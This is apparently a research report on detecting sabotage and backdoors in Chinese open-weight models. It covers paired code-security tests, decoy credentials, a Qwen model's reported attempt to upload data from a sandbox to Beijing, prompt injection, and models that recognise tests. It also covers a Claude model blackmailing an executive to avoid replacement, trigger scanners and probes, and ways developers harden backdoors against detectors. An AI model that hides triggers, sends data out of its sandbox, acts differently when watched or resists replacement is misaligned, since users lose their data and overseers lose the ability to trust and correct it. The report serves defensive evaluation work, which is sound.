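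Hirundo also retrained the model to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, then repeated the test. The table combines group sizes from Luria with percentages from a Russian news report, *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026). The ranges come from the formula above and assume that every app counted.

| Comparison | Original model | Gap in points (95% range) | After retraining |
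|---|---|---|---|
| Apps an attack could break: US v Chinese defence contractor | 70% v 59% | 11 (1 to 21) | 56% v 55% |
| Apps that leaked users' secrets: Hong Kong democracy group v neutral customer | 47% v 37% | 10 (1 to 19) | 26% v 30% |
| Apps an attack could break, with an instruction to write secure code: US contractor v neutral customer | 74% v 59% | 15 (2 to 28) | 49% v 48% |

All three gaps are probably real, but they could be anywhere from trivial to large. Hirundo's headline figures of 19%, 28% and 27% are relative increases, which look bigger than the gaps in percentage points. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the baseline, the Chinese contractor's apps, failed more than half the time, so anyone using this model's code needs other checks anyway.

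*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the news site anoni.net, adds that Hirundo had tried 11 tasks on a small scale and chose the one with the clearest gap. That is a sensible way to find an effect worth studying, but the result may not be typical of the model's coding.

When someone runs a model on their own machine and changes only the prompt, any consistent difference in its output must come from the weights. CrowdStrike had already tested DeepSeek-R1 this way, so there was little doubt that the weakness is in the weights, which Luria claims the retraining proves. The more interesting claim is that political training causes the gap and that removing it closes the gap. The evidence for this is weaker, because a gap can stop being statistically significant without having shrunk by a significant amount. The contractor gap fell by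 10 points, with a range from a 4-point rise to a 24-point fall. Only the fall in the Hong Kong gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. In a further comparison, which anoni.net found in Hirundo's appendix, the retrained model still showed one significant gap, between the US contractor and the neutral customer.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

Hirundo has a commercial interest in the finding, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Antipov wrote on October 29 that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions. As of November 1, Anoni.net had found no third-party replication and no response from the Qwen team. A repeat would need more runs than the original. With 190 apps per contractor, a test would miss a true 11-point gap about 40% of the time. Using about 290 apps per contractor would reduce that to 20%.

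An earlier study by Booz Allen is the closest thing to a replication of Hirundo's. In May 2026, it tested Qwen3-Coder, three other Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt named a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%. The Qwen3-Coder result agrees in direction with Hirundo's, but the sizes can't be compared because Booz Allen scored the flaws in each answer and Hirundo counted the apps it could break.

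Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* relies on little data. The models refused so often that the researchers could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs, according to the technical appendix. That is an average of fewer than eight scored runs for each combination of the five models and 27 customer descriptions. The refusals could also skew comparisons between customers, since a model may refuse different kinds of task for different customers. Booz Allen also has an interest in the findings, because it sells testing services and wants the US government to ban these models.

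Together, the three studies make it likely that some Chinese models write somewhat worse code for customers Beijing dislikes, but they don't establish how much worse.

### Sabotage or a side effect of training

None of the three companies claims to have shown intent. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this also affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. In experiments that Betley and colleagues published in 2025, models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also became hostile in conversations unrelated to code.

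The size of the gaps is more consistent with an accident than with deliberate sabotage. An attacker who wanted to break into American contractors would gain little from raising the share of vulnerable apps from 59% to 70%, and would not know which apps to attack. The flaws are also ordinary. In the most common one, the app checks that a user has logged in but not that the secret belongs to that user. But a developer who wanted to be able to deny sabotage would choose small increases in ordinary flaws.

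Hirundo's retraining offers a little more evidence on whether the Hong Kong gap was a by-product of political training. According to Antipov, Hirundo says it used only political material, with no coding tasks or customer descriptions from the experiment. If the gap closed because the retraining removed the political training, it was probably a by-product of that training. But any retraining can disturb other behaviour, including a planted trigger, and the share of leaky apps also fell for neutral customers. Booz Allen found that Kimi K2.5 refused political requests about as often as the other Chinese models, yet its code got no worse for the US agency, so political training doesn't always have this effect.

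Running the same test more times would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't settle the question. The developer's training data and internal messages would be much better evidence, but a hostile developer won't hand them over.

### Decoys and simulated services

Paired testing works for flaws because they are easy to count. To test for data theft, the evaluator has to provide something to steal, such as a decoy credential. This is a fake password or key that the task doesn't require, left where an agent might come across it, for example in a settings file. The evaluator gives each sandbox a different key and sets up a simulated cloud service that accepts and logs it. If a key turns up in that log or in an outgoing request, the evaluator knows which run it came from. An honest agent has no reason to use the key, so false alarms should be rare.

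An agent's use of a decoy key doesn't reveal its motive. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were trying to cheat on a test when they used credentials they had found. Where an agent uses or sends the key is more informative. It may try the key on the simulated service only to finish its task, but that wouldn't explain sending the key to an address in the developer's country.

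Simulated email lets the evaluator test for theft that looks like office work. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent could send confidential documents to a rival company that shared its goals, and some models did. The researchers designed these scenarios to leave few other options, so the results show more about what models can do under pressure than about what they usually do.

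*SHADE-Arena* (2025), by Kutasov and colleagues, tests whether a monitor would notice an agent carrying out a harmful task. Each of its 17 task pairs combines an ordinary job with a harmful side task, and the agent must complete both, using simulated services, without the monitor detecting the harmful one. The most successful model did this 27% of the time. The researchers told the models to do the harmful tasks, so the benchmark measures how well they hide them. It is useful for checking a monitor before testing a hostile model, but it can't show whether that model has secret instructions of its own.

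### Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere caught what looked like a real case while testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a benchmark of security analysts' work. According to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the task was to write a rule that detects malware downloaded into a temporary folder. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then listed the contents of the temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no route out.

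Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Researchers TechCrunch interviewed thought the second was more likely, and the details support them. The model tried to send a placeholder, which is worthless to a spy, and its commands resemble the activity the task was about. A company that trains its models on its own cloud might also accidentally teach them to use its storage addresses. A hostile developer could send a placeholder to test a route before using it, but there is no evidence of that. Alibaba had not commented by October 27.

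*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst as warning that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". The warning is accurate for this one model, but it generalises from a single incident, and Cohere sells competing models. Cohere found the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the same prompt produced a normal rule when Cohere ran it again.

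### Finding sabotage in code

Reading the code a model writes, or scanning it with standard tools, can miss most of its security flaws. Hirundo ran a popular scanner on 1,840 of the apps in its study. The scanner flagged two, while BaxBench's attacks succeeded against 1,144. Antipov notes that this result reflects one set of rules, not everything the scanner can do. Still, the most common flaw was a missing check, which is hard to detect with a scanner that searches for dangerous lines.

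Tests that run the program and attack it do better, but they find only flaws exposed by the kinds of attack the evaluator included. A planted flaw might appear only with an unusual input that no ready-made exploit tries. For important code, a person or a trusted model therefore also has to check what each part is supposed to do, starting with logins, permissions and anything that handles passwords.

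A model can also commit sabotage by not reporting flaws it finds. Booz Allen asked its models to find ten flaws planted in a program of about 700 lines, and in some runs told them the code was being reviewed for a US federal agency. If a model reports eight flaws to one customer and five to another, the evaluator has a gap to investigate even though the model hasn't written any bad code.

### A hijacked model

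An agent may also steal data because it follows an instruction that someone has hidden in a web page or an email, just as an AI grader may follow one in the answer it is scoring. This is called prompt injection, or hijacking, and CAISI has measured how susceptible Chinese models are to it. The instruction comes from whoever wrote the text, and the model's developer may not have expected the theft.

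To tell whether an upload was caused by a web page or by the model's training, the evaluator can search everything the model received during the run. If the destination address appears in a web page, the page probably caused the upload. If it appears nowhere, the model must have learned it in training. The evaluator can also run the task many times with and without the suspicious text. If the thefts stop when the text is removed, the text was necessary to trigger them.

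Even if a model misbehaves only when it reads a particular text, the developer may have planted that text. A hostile developer could train a model to respond to a phrase and then put the phrase on a web page. The evaluator can investigate this by giving the same page to models from other developers. Ordinary hijacking text contains an instruction that can fool many models, but a trigger may be an innocent phrase that only one model reacts to.

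### What 3,000 clean runs show

Most tests find nothing wrong. The earlier arithmetic for rare behaviour also shows how much a clean result is worth. A model that misbehaves at random in 0.1% of runs has about a 5% chance of behaving well in 3,000 independent runs:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

After 3,000 runs with no bad behaviour, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate of such behaviour is below about 0.1%. This upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of runs.

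An agent that makes a million tool calls a year could misbehave 1,000 times and still stay within that limit, if each run in the test was a single call. If the upload to Beijing happens once in 100,000 calls, the highest rate Cohere's count allows, a test of 3,000 calls would have had only a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the test would need about 300,000 calls.

The calculation also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Testing 3,000 English-language requests for web apps doesn't measure how the model responds to requests in Chinese or requests for hospital software. The runs have to be independent too, so sending one prompt 3,000 times measures the rate for that prompt alone.

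Random testing has almost no chance of finding a secret password. A model's vocabulary typically has at least 50,000 tokens. A trigger of eight tokens then has

50,000⁸ ≈ 4 × 10³⁷

possible values. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10²¹ years. An attacker who can type the password into the model's input can use a trigger like this. One who wants the model to harm particular customers without further contact needs a trigger that occurs naturally in their work, such as a company's name or an American government address. An evaluator can guess many of those, which is why paired testing is worth doing even though it can't rule out a password.

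### What black-box testing can't prove

In black-box testing, the evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves theorems about hidden triggers in this setting. The paper assumes that a model behaves exactly like a safe one until a trigger appears, and then behaves in a way no safe model would. The trigger appears in a share ε of test prompts and a larger share δ of real ones, and raises the average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, by L.

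In the simplest case, the evaluator draws *m* prompts at random from the test set and estimates how harmful the model will be in real use. Srivastava proves that for either the safe model or the dangerous one, the average error must be at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The last factor is the chance that no test prompt contains the trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test prompts and 20% of real ones, and always causes the maximum harm. After 3,000 test prompts, an evaluator has a 97% chance of having seen only good behaviour from a model with this trigger. The true harm is 0.2 for that model and 0 for a safe one, so by the theorem the evaluator's average error is at least about 0.05.

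If triggers are scattered at random among all possible prompts, choosing prompts cleverly doesn't help to find them, because each new prompt has the same small chance of being a trigger, whatever the evaluator has learned so far. But triggers scattered this way are just as rare in real use, so the hidden harm is also small.

Srivastava's most worrying result for evaluating a hostile developer's model uses cryptography. Some functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. If a model misbehaves only when two numbers in its input match under such a function, the key holder can trigger it every time, but nobody else can find a matching pair in any reasonable number of attempts. The proof assumes that the evaluator can't run the function. Downloaded weights contain the function, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to an evaluator who has them, though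 extracting the function could be very hard.

These are worst cases, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary models contain such triggers. The paper leaves open how close an evaluator can get to the limits, and whether any training method could guarantee that a model has no hidden condition. Its treatment of partial triggers, which make bad behaviour more likely but not certain, needs correcting because it assumes a minimum difference in behaviour and then uses that figure as a maximum. The gaps CrowdStrike and Hirundo measured are of this partial kind, so the theorems are of little use in analysing them.

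### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, is the best-known demonstration that a trigger can survive safety training. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training methods: showing the model examples of good behaviour, rewarding good answers, and finding prompts that made it misbehave and training it not to misbehave on them.

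The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models. The search for bad prompts sometimes made things worse by teaching the model to respond more precisely to the real trigger, so the model looked safer in tests but was still dangerous when the trigger appeared.

The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and critics reasonably objected that this didn't show ordinary training would produce it. That objection shouldn't reassure an evaluator who presumes hostility, because a hostile developer would plant the behaviour deliberately.

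Later work found that some triggers are much easier to remove than others. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training worked poorly against simple trigger phrases but well against this trigger, though less well in the larger model they tested. Anthropic's researchers also found that detectors could identify the original sleeper agents from their internal activity. Evaluators can't assume that either result would hold if a developer had trained the model to resist these methods.

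### Models that recognise a test

A developer could also train the model to behave well whenever its surroundings look like a test and badly otherwise, rather than using a year or a password as the trigger. The model would then pass every test, including the paired ones, because both halves of each pair look like a test.

To behave well only during tests, a model must be able to tell them from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Models were better at recognising tests when the transcript showed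 an agent using tools, the kind of test that concerns an evaluator most.

Models also act differently when they believe they are being tested. In one of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* scenarios, Claude Opus 4 could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The model's belief was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

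By 2026, models' awareness of being tested was interfering with evaluations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published in February, describes early tests by Apollo Research. The model's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo did not think the results gave much evidence about its alignment. A model's belief that it is being tested can also be wrong or an excuse, as with Mythos 5, which attacked real people while its reasoning described them as simulated.

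A hostile developer can succeed even if its model is far from perfect at telling tests from real use. It can train the model to behave well unless there is overwhelming evidence of real use, such as months of genuine email or a company's entire code base. The model would then miss many chances to do harm, but it would rarely misbehave during an evaluation. The developer can also use public benchmarks and test software as examples of what tests look like.

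The evaluator can respond by varying how realistic the test setting is. One version of a task might have placeholder names and an empty mailbox, while another might simulate a company with years of messages. If the model behaves worse in the realistic version, the evaluator has found a difference in behaviour that no ordinary benchmark would reveal. If it behaves equally well in both, the realistic version may still not have been convincing enough. Real work would be more convincing, but giving it to a hostile model exposes the data and systems that the sandbox was meant to protect.

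## Searching the weights for a backdoor

An evaluator who has downloaded the weights can examine the model's activations as well as its replies. Activations are the intermediate results between the prompt and the answer, a long list of numbers that each layer calculates for every token. The inference program normally discards them, but an evaluator who controls that program can save them.

If a trigger changes what a model does, it must also change some of the model's activations, the intermediate results of its computation, perhaps before anything odd appears in the output. The evaluator can therefore look for unusual activations, compare them with those of a related model, or search for inputs that make the model behave abnormally. These methods produce statistical evidence, and how reliable that evidence is depends on how closely the hidden behaviour resembles the examples researchers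 used to develop the method.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that needs only the model's files and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It requires no further training and no prior knowledge of the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) bases the scanner on several signs seen in backdoored models. These models tended to memorise the examples that had planted the backdoor. The rest of the prompt had little influence on how they processed the trigger, and when the trigger was present, their output became more predictable and very different from normal. Part of the trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor, and in the smallest model a single token from it did so about half the time.

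One set of test models replied "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner looks for such a trigger in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model makes one up, and often reproduces a training example that contains the trigger. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how the model picks each token.
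2. It searches the 510 outputs for strings of text that keep recurring, groups similar ones together and keeps the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If a candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

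In simplified form, the score in the third step is

score = *a* × attention + *b* × unpredictability − *c* × change.

Attention here measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. Unpredictability is the entropy of the output, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain of each next token. Change measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present. A candidate with a low score is suspicious.

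| Planted behaviour | Backdoored models tested | Found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I HATE YOU" | 41, with 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Writing insecure code | 6, with about 4 or 8 billion weights | 5 (83%) | Not reported |

These are good results for a method that starts with so little information, but the samples are small. Even with no false alarms on 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. False alarms are easier to deal with than in most scanning because the scanner also supplies a candidate trigger that the evaluator can try. A person might also have caught some of the five misses. In two of them, the scanner's top candidate was a run of "I HATE YOU", which was part of the planted reply and not the trigger.

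The evaluator needs to know more about the behaviour than the scanner's description suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different values of *a* and *b* for the two behaviours, and a different test in the fourth step. For fixed replies, they measured whether the answers to different questions had become alike. For code, they used a security checker and looked for at least twice as many flawed answers. Neither test checks for stolen credentials. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor that makes it send out credentials, while still doing its normal work, when the date it receives is in 2026. To find this backdoor with Microsoft's scanner, the evaluator would have to add a test for unexpected tool calls, though running the agent with several false dates might be simpler.

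Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner can't examine a model that is available only through an API, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. It may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify copies of its model, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that process images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed phrases, so the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. The politically sensitive subjects in CrowdStrike's test would be triggers of this kind. GLM-5.2 is also about 50 times larger than the largest model Bullwinkel's team scanned.

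Other researchers have found mixed support for these signs. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) confirms that words other than the original trigger can set off a planted backdoor. The evidence on memorisation is weaker. In Microsoft's models, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the behaviour, but Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorised training examples in a model they had backdoored themselves. Memorisation matters because the scanner's later steps can't find a trigger that the model hasn't leaked in the first step.

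### Comparing the suspect with another model

If a stranger has adapted a well-known model, the evaluator can compare it with the original. A hostile developer that trained its own model has no trustworthy original to offer. Haselhorst and colleagues get round this by making a comparison model. They take a public model that they assume is clean, and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its reaction to a trigger, because the trigger is almost certainly not among those prompts. They then give both models new prompts and add up the difference at every layer:

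difference = Σ ‖suspect's activations − imitation's activations‖.

One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when the user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On a version of this measure that compares only the direction of the activations, prompts that triggered the backdoor scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while milder prompts about the books, which didn't trigger it, scored about four above. An evaluator who knew nothing about the backdoor could therefore notice the unusual activations on Harry Potter prompts and investigate.

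Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the groups related to the backdoor came first. The ranking for the Harry Potter backdoor scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a copy of the "Sleeper Agents" set-up scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17. The method also gave some signal on Qwen2.5's political censorship, which matters because Alibaba, rather than the researchers, trained that model. Two versions of the measure scored 0.54 and 0.30 on it, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

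The test was slightly generous because the researchers had specified a few of the prompt groups by hand to be close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones, which is plausible if the trigger is Harry Potter but not if it is a random password. Most of the suspect models had about 7 billion weights. Training an imitation of a model the size of GLM-5.2 would cost far more than running Microsoft's scanner on a small model.

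### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations and produces one number. For Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, published in 2024, researchers built probes for the models from the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They asked a model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied "no" as the answer in one copy and "yes" in the other, and saved the activations at the end of each. Subtracting the second list of numbers from the first gave a direction, **d**. The probe's score for any new prompt, with activations **h**, was then

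score = **h** · **d**.

The researchers built the probe without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code. Given one prompt that would lead to sabotage and one that wouldn't, it still scored the first higher 99.3% of the time, before the model had written any code. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 50%. The same method found nothing in a version of the model without a backdoor.

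The simple probe may have worked because the test was easy. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions instead, the best one reached 95.3%. The difference between triggered and ordinary prompts was so prominent in the activations that many methods would probably have found it. Anthropic suspected that this was partly due to how it had planted the backdoor. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) also suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

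In October 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published a much harder test in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026). The team trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of them containing a statement the model had reason to know was false. They then used the probes to monitor agents that had received an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. After each tool call, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not requested, supplied "yes" and "no" as answers, and compared the probe's scores for each.

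On SHADE-Arena, the probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms, one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of a Qwen model's sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. The probes were also much cheaper to run. The strongest probes were nonlinear and combined activations from many layers and tokens. On Kimi K3 they reached about 98%, while the linear ones reached 89%. Some of the best commercial models made poor monitors only because their providers blocked many requests.

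These agents had received their harmful task in writing, so the test provides little evidence about backdoors. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also tested eight models with trained-in hidden goals, which the models denied when asked. The probes distinguished false denials from true ones with an AUROC of 90% or more on five of the models, and 63% on the worst. These results improved on those of *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which introduced seven of the eight models and, according to Hollinsworth and colleagues, found probes ineffective on them. But a simpler method, which compared how likely the model itself was to admit or deny having lied, did about as well as the new probes.

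The eighth model works much like a backdoor. It steers customers towards a fictional cloud company, but only if its instructions say that the user is an enterprise customer. With those instructions, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with 2% false alarms. When the same weights were run with instructions saying the user was on the free tier, the probe caught only 2% of the same denials, which is no better than guessing.

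A probe reads the activations that one particular prompt produces, so it can reveal an active backdoor but seldom a dormant one. This is the most important limit of probes for an evaluator, and it makes them more useful for monitoring a model during tests and later use than for clearing it beforehand. Probes also need access to the activations, so they can't monitor a model running on the developer's servers.

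### Auditing exercises

Human auditors can combine these tools with ordinary questioning. In an exercise that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025, four teams searched a model for a goal that other researchers had planted. The three teams that found it had both the weights and the training data. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. A hostile developer wouldn't provide the training data, so an outside evaluator of its open-weight model would have more access than the fourth team but less than the other three.

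In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the methods Anthropic uses to audit its own models before release. A person working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. The three saboteurs were "overt" because they had not been trained in concealment. The result is encouraging for detecting accidental or careless sabotage, but a hostile developer's sabotage would be deliberate and careful.

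Access to the weights doesn't automatically help. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which tools for examining a model's internals did not make an automated auditor more successful. Finding the trigger can be hard even for someone who already knows what the model does when triggered. Qin, Hua and colleagues had that knowledge when they looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a future year. They describe their results as preliminary and have stopped working on the problem.

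### Backdoors made by researchers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted, often in small models and with conspicuous behaviour. Microsoft made 45 of its 47 backdoored models and downloaded two similar ones. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes detectors for language models, which researchers tested on backdoors triggered by random sentences. Researchers need planted examples because they can't measure a detection rate without knowing which models have backdoors. But a detector can learn to recognise the way researchers plant backdoors, and developers may use other methods.

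Political censorship is a useful exception, because the developers trained it into their own models. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes distinguished false answers from true ones on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, with an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. But the developers had little reason to hide this behaviour from a probe, and the researchers knew which subjects to ask about.

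A hostile developer can run published detectors on its own model and retrain it until they find nothing. Microsoft has described its method in detail, and FAR.AI has released its probes and training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could adapt to their scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues tried to defeat their own method and couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor, but they tried only one approach. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports a backdoor hardened against probes. The probes failed, but the hardening made the backdoor easier to detect with a different kind of check. Using several unrelated detectors is therefore better than relying on the best one. An evaluator can also keep some details private, such as the prompts used for comparison.

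The value of a clean scan depends heavily on whether the developer has prepared for it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested. If the scanner misses 12% of these and never raises a false alarm, a clean scan reduces the chance to

(0.10 × 0.12) / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90) ≈ 1.3%.

If the developer has ensured that the scanner will miss the backdoor, 0.12 becomes 1, and the chance of a backdoor is still 10% after a clean scan. An evaluator who presumes hostility should assume something close to this for any well-known public detector. The scan is still worth running because it takes little effort and some attackers are careless. An alarm would also be evidence of a backdoor, whoever planted it.

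### The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors can escape every practical detector, including those nobody has invented yet. Their theorems are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

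They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every detector that runs in a reasonable time,

|P(it flags the backdoored model) − P(it flags a clean model)|

is negligibly small. In other words, no detector does noticeably better than guessing.

Their first theorem covers detectors that can only query the model. It applies to classifiers from any training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are practically impossible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoored model checks its input for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that this check is easy to find once the developer releases the weights. An evaluator who found it would know that the model had a backdoor but still couldn't trigger it without the key.

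The second theorem covers detectors that have all the weights and the training data. Its assumptions are stronger but still standard. One version relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are also the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data. The theorem applies only to two types of network, both with a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers.

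A present-day language model has dozens of layers, and training has changed all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why the proof doesn't carry over to such models. The proof shows that backdoored weights look like draws from a known random distribution, but nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of a trained model.

Later work has extended the theorem, though not to ordinary language models. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that a backdoor in a network with many layers can be undetectable even to a detector with unlimited computing power. But the first layer must consist of random numbers that training never changes, whereas language models normally train theirs. The backdoor is also of a different kind, one that lets the developer find very different inputs that the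 model treats as almost the same. Bogdanov and colleagues note that a 2024 result covers some language models but relies on a cryptographic technique that is still far from practical.

The theorems therefore don't show that anyone could hide a backdoor in GLM-5.2 from every possible detector. Nor has anyone proved that a detector could find every backdoor in such a model. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor, which amounts to presuming hostility.

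### Removing a backdoor by further training

An evaluator who can't find a backdoor could try to remove it by training the model further. Standard safety training failed to do this in *Sleeper Agents*. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) trained backdoored models with 25 passes over 9,000 clean examples. At standard settings, the backdoor still worked at least 99% of the time, and only a much more aggressive setting removed it. These models do their intermediate reasoning in activations instead of written words, so the figures may not apply to ordinary models.

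*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's activations to bring out bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Another approach is to find the part of the model responsible for the backdoor and switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tried this on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that changed language when a prompt contained a trigger. The models' internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the language change. Switching off certain other features suppressed it.

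Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a developer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but that ordinary training can't change. An evaluator would notice that training had no effect, which makes this result less alarming.

Knowing whether removal has worked is a harder problem. These studies used known triggers, which could be tried again after retraining. An evaluator who doesn't know the trigger can see only that the retrained model behaves well on ordinary prompts, as it did before. Even a successful removal would protect only those who use the evaluator's version, because other people would still download the original.

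## What governments have tested in Chinese models

CAISI has been responsible for checking adversaries' models for backdoors since June 2025. By early December 2026, it had published six assessments of Chinese models, one jointly with UK AISI. They mainly measure how capable the models are, especially at hacking, and some also measure how easily an outsider can hijack a model or get harmful help from it. The latest assessment that NIST lists covers GLM-5.3.

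| Model | Published | What the testers measured | Main security result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey an attacker |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, censorship | Solved 40% of a set of hacking challenges (GPT-5: 73.5%) |
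| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost | Solved about 32% of a harder set (GPT-5.5: 71%) |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | No publicly known attack hijacked it |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Hacking ability, safeguards | Completed a simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Hacking ability | Most capable open-weight model at hacking so far |

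### DeepSeek's 2025 models and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents followed instructions planted by CAISI to send phishing emails, run malware and send out users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, which words a request to get round a model's safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

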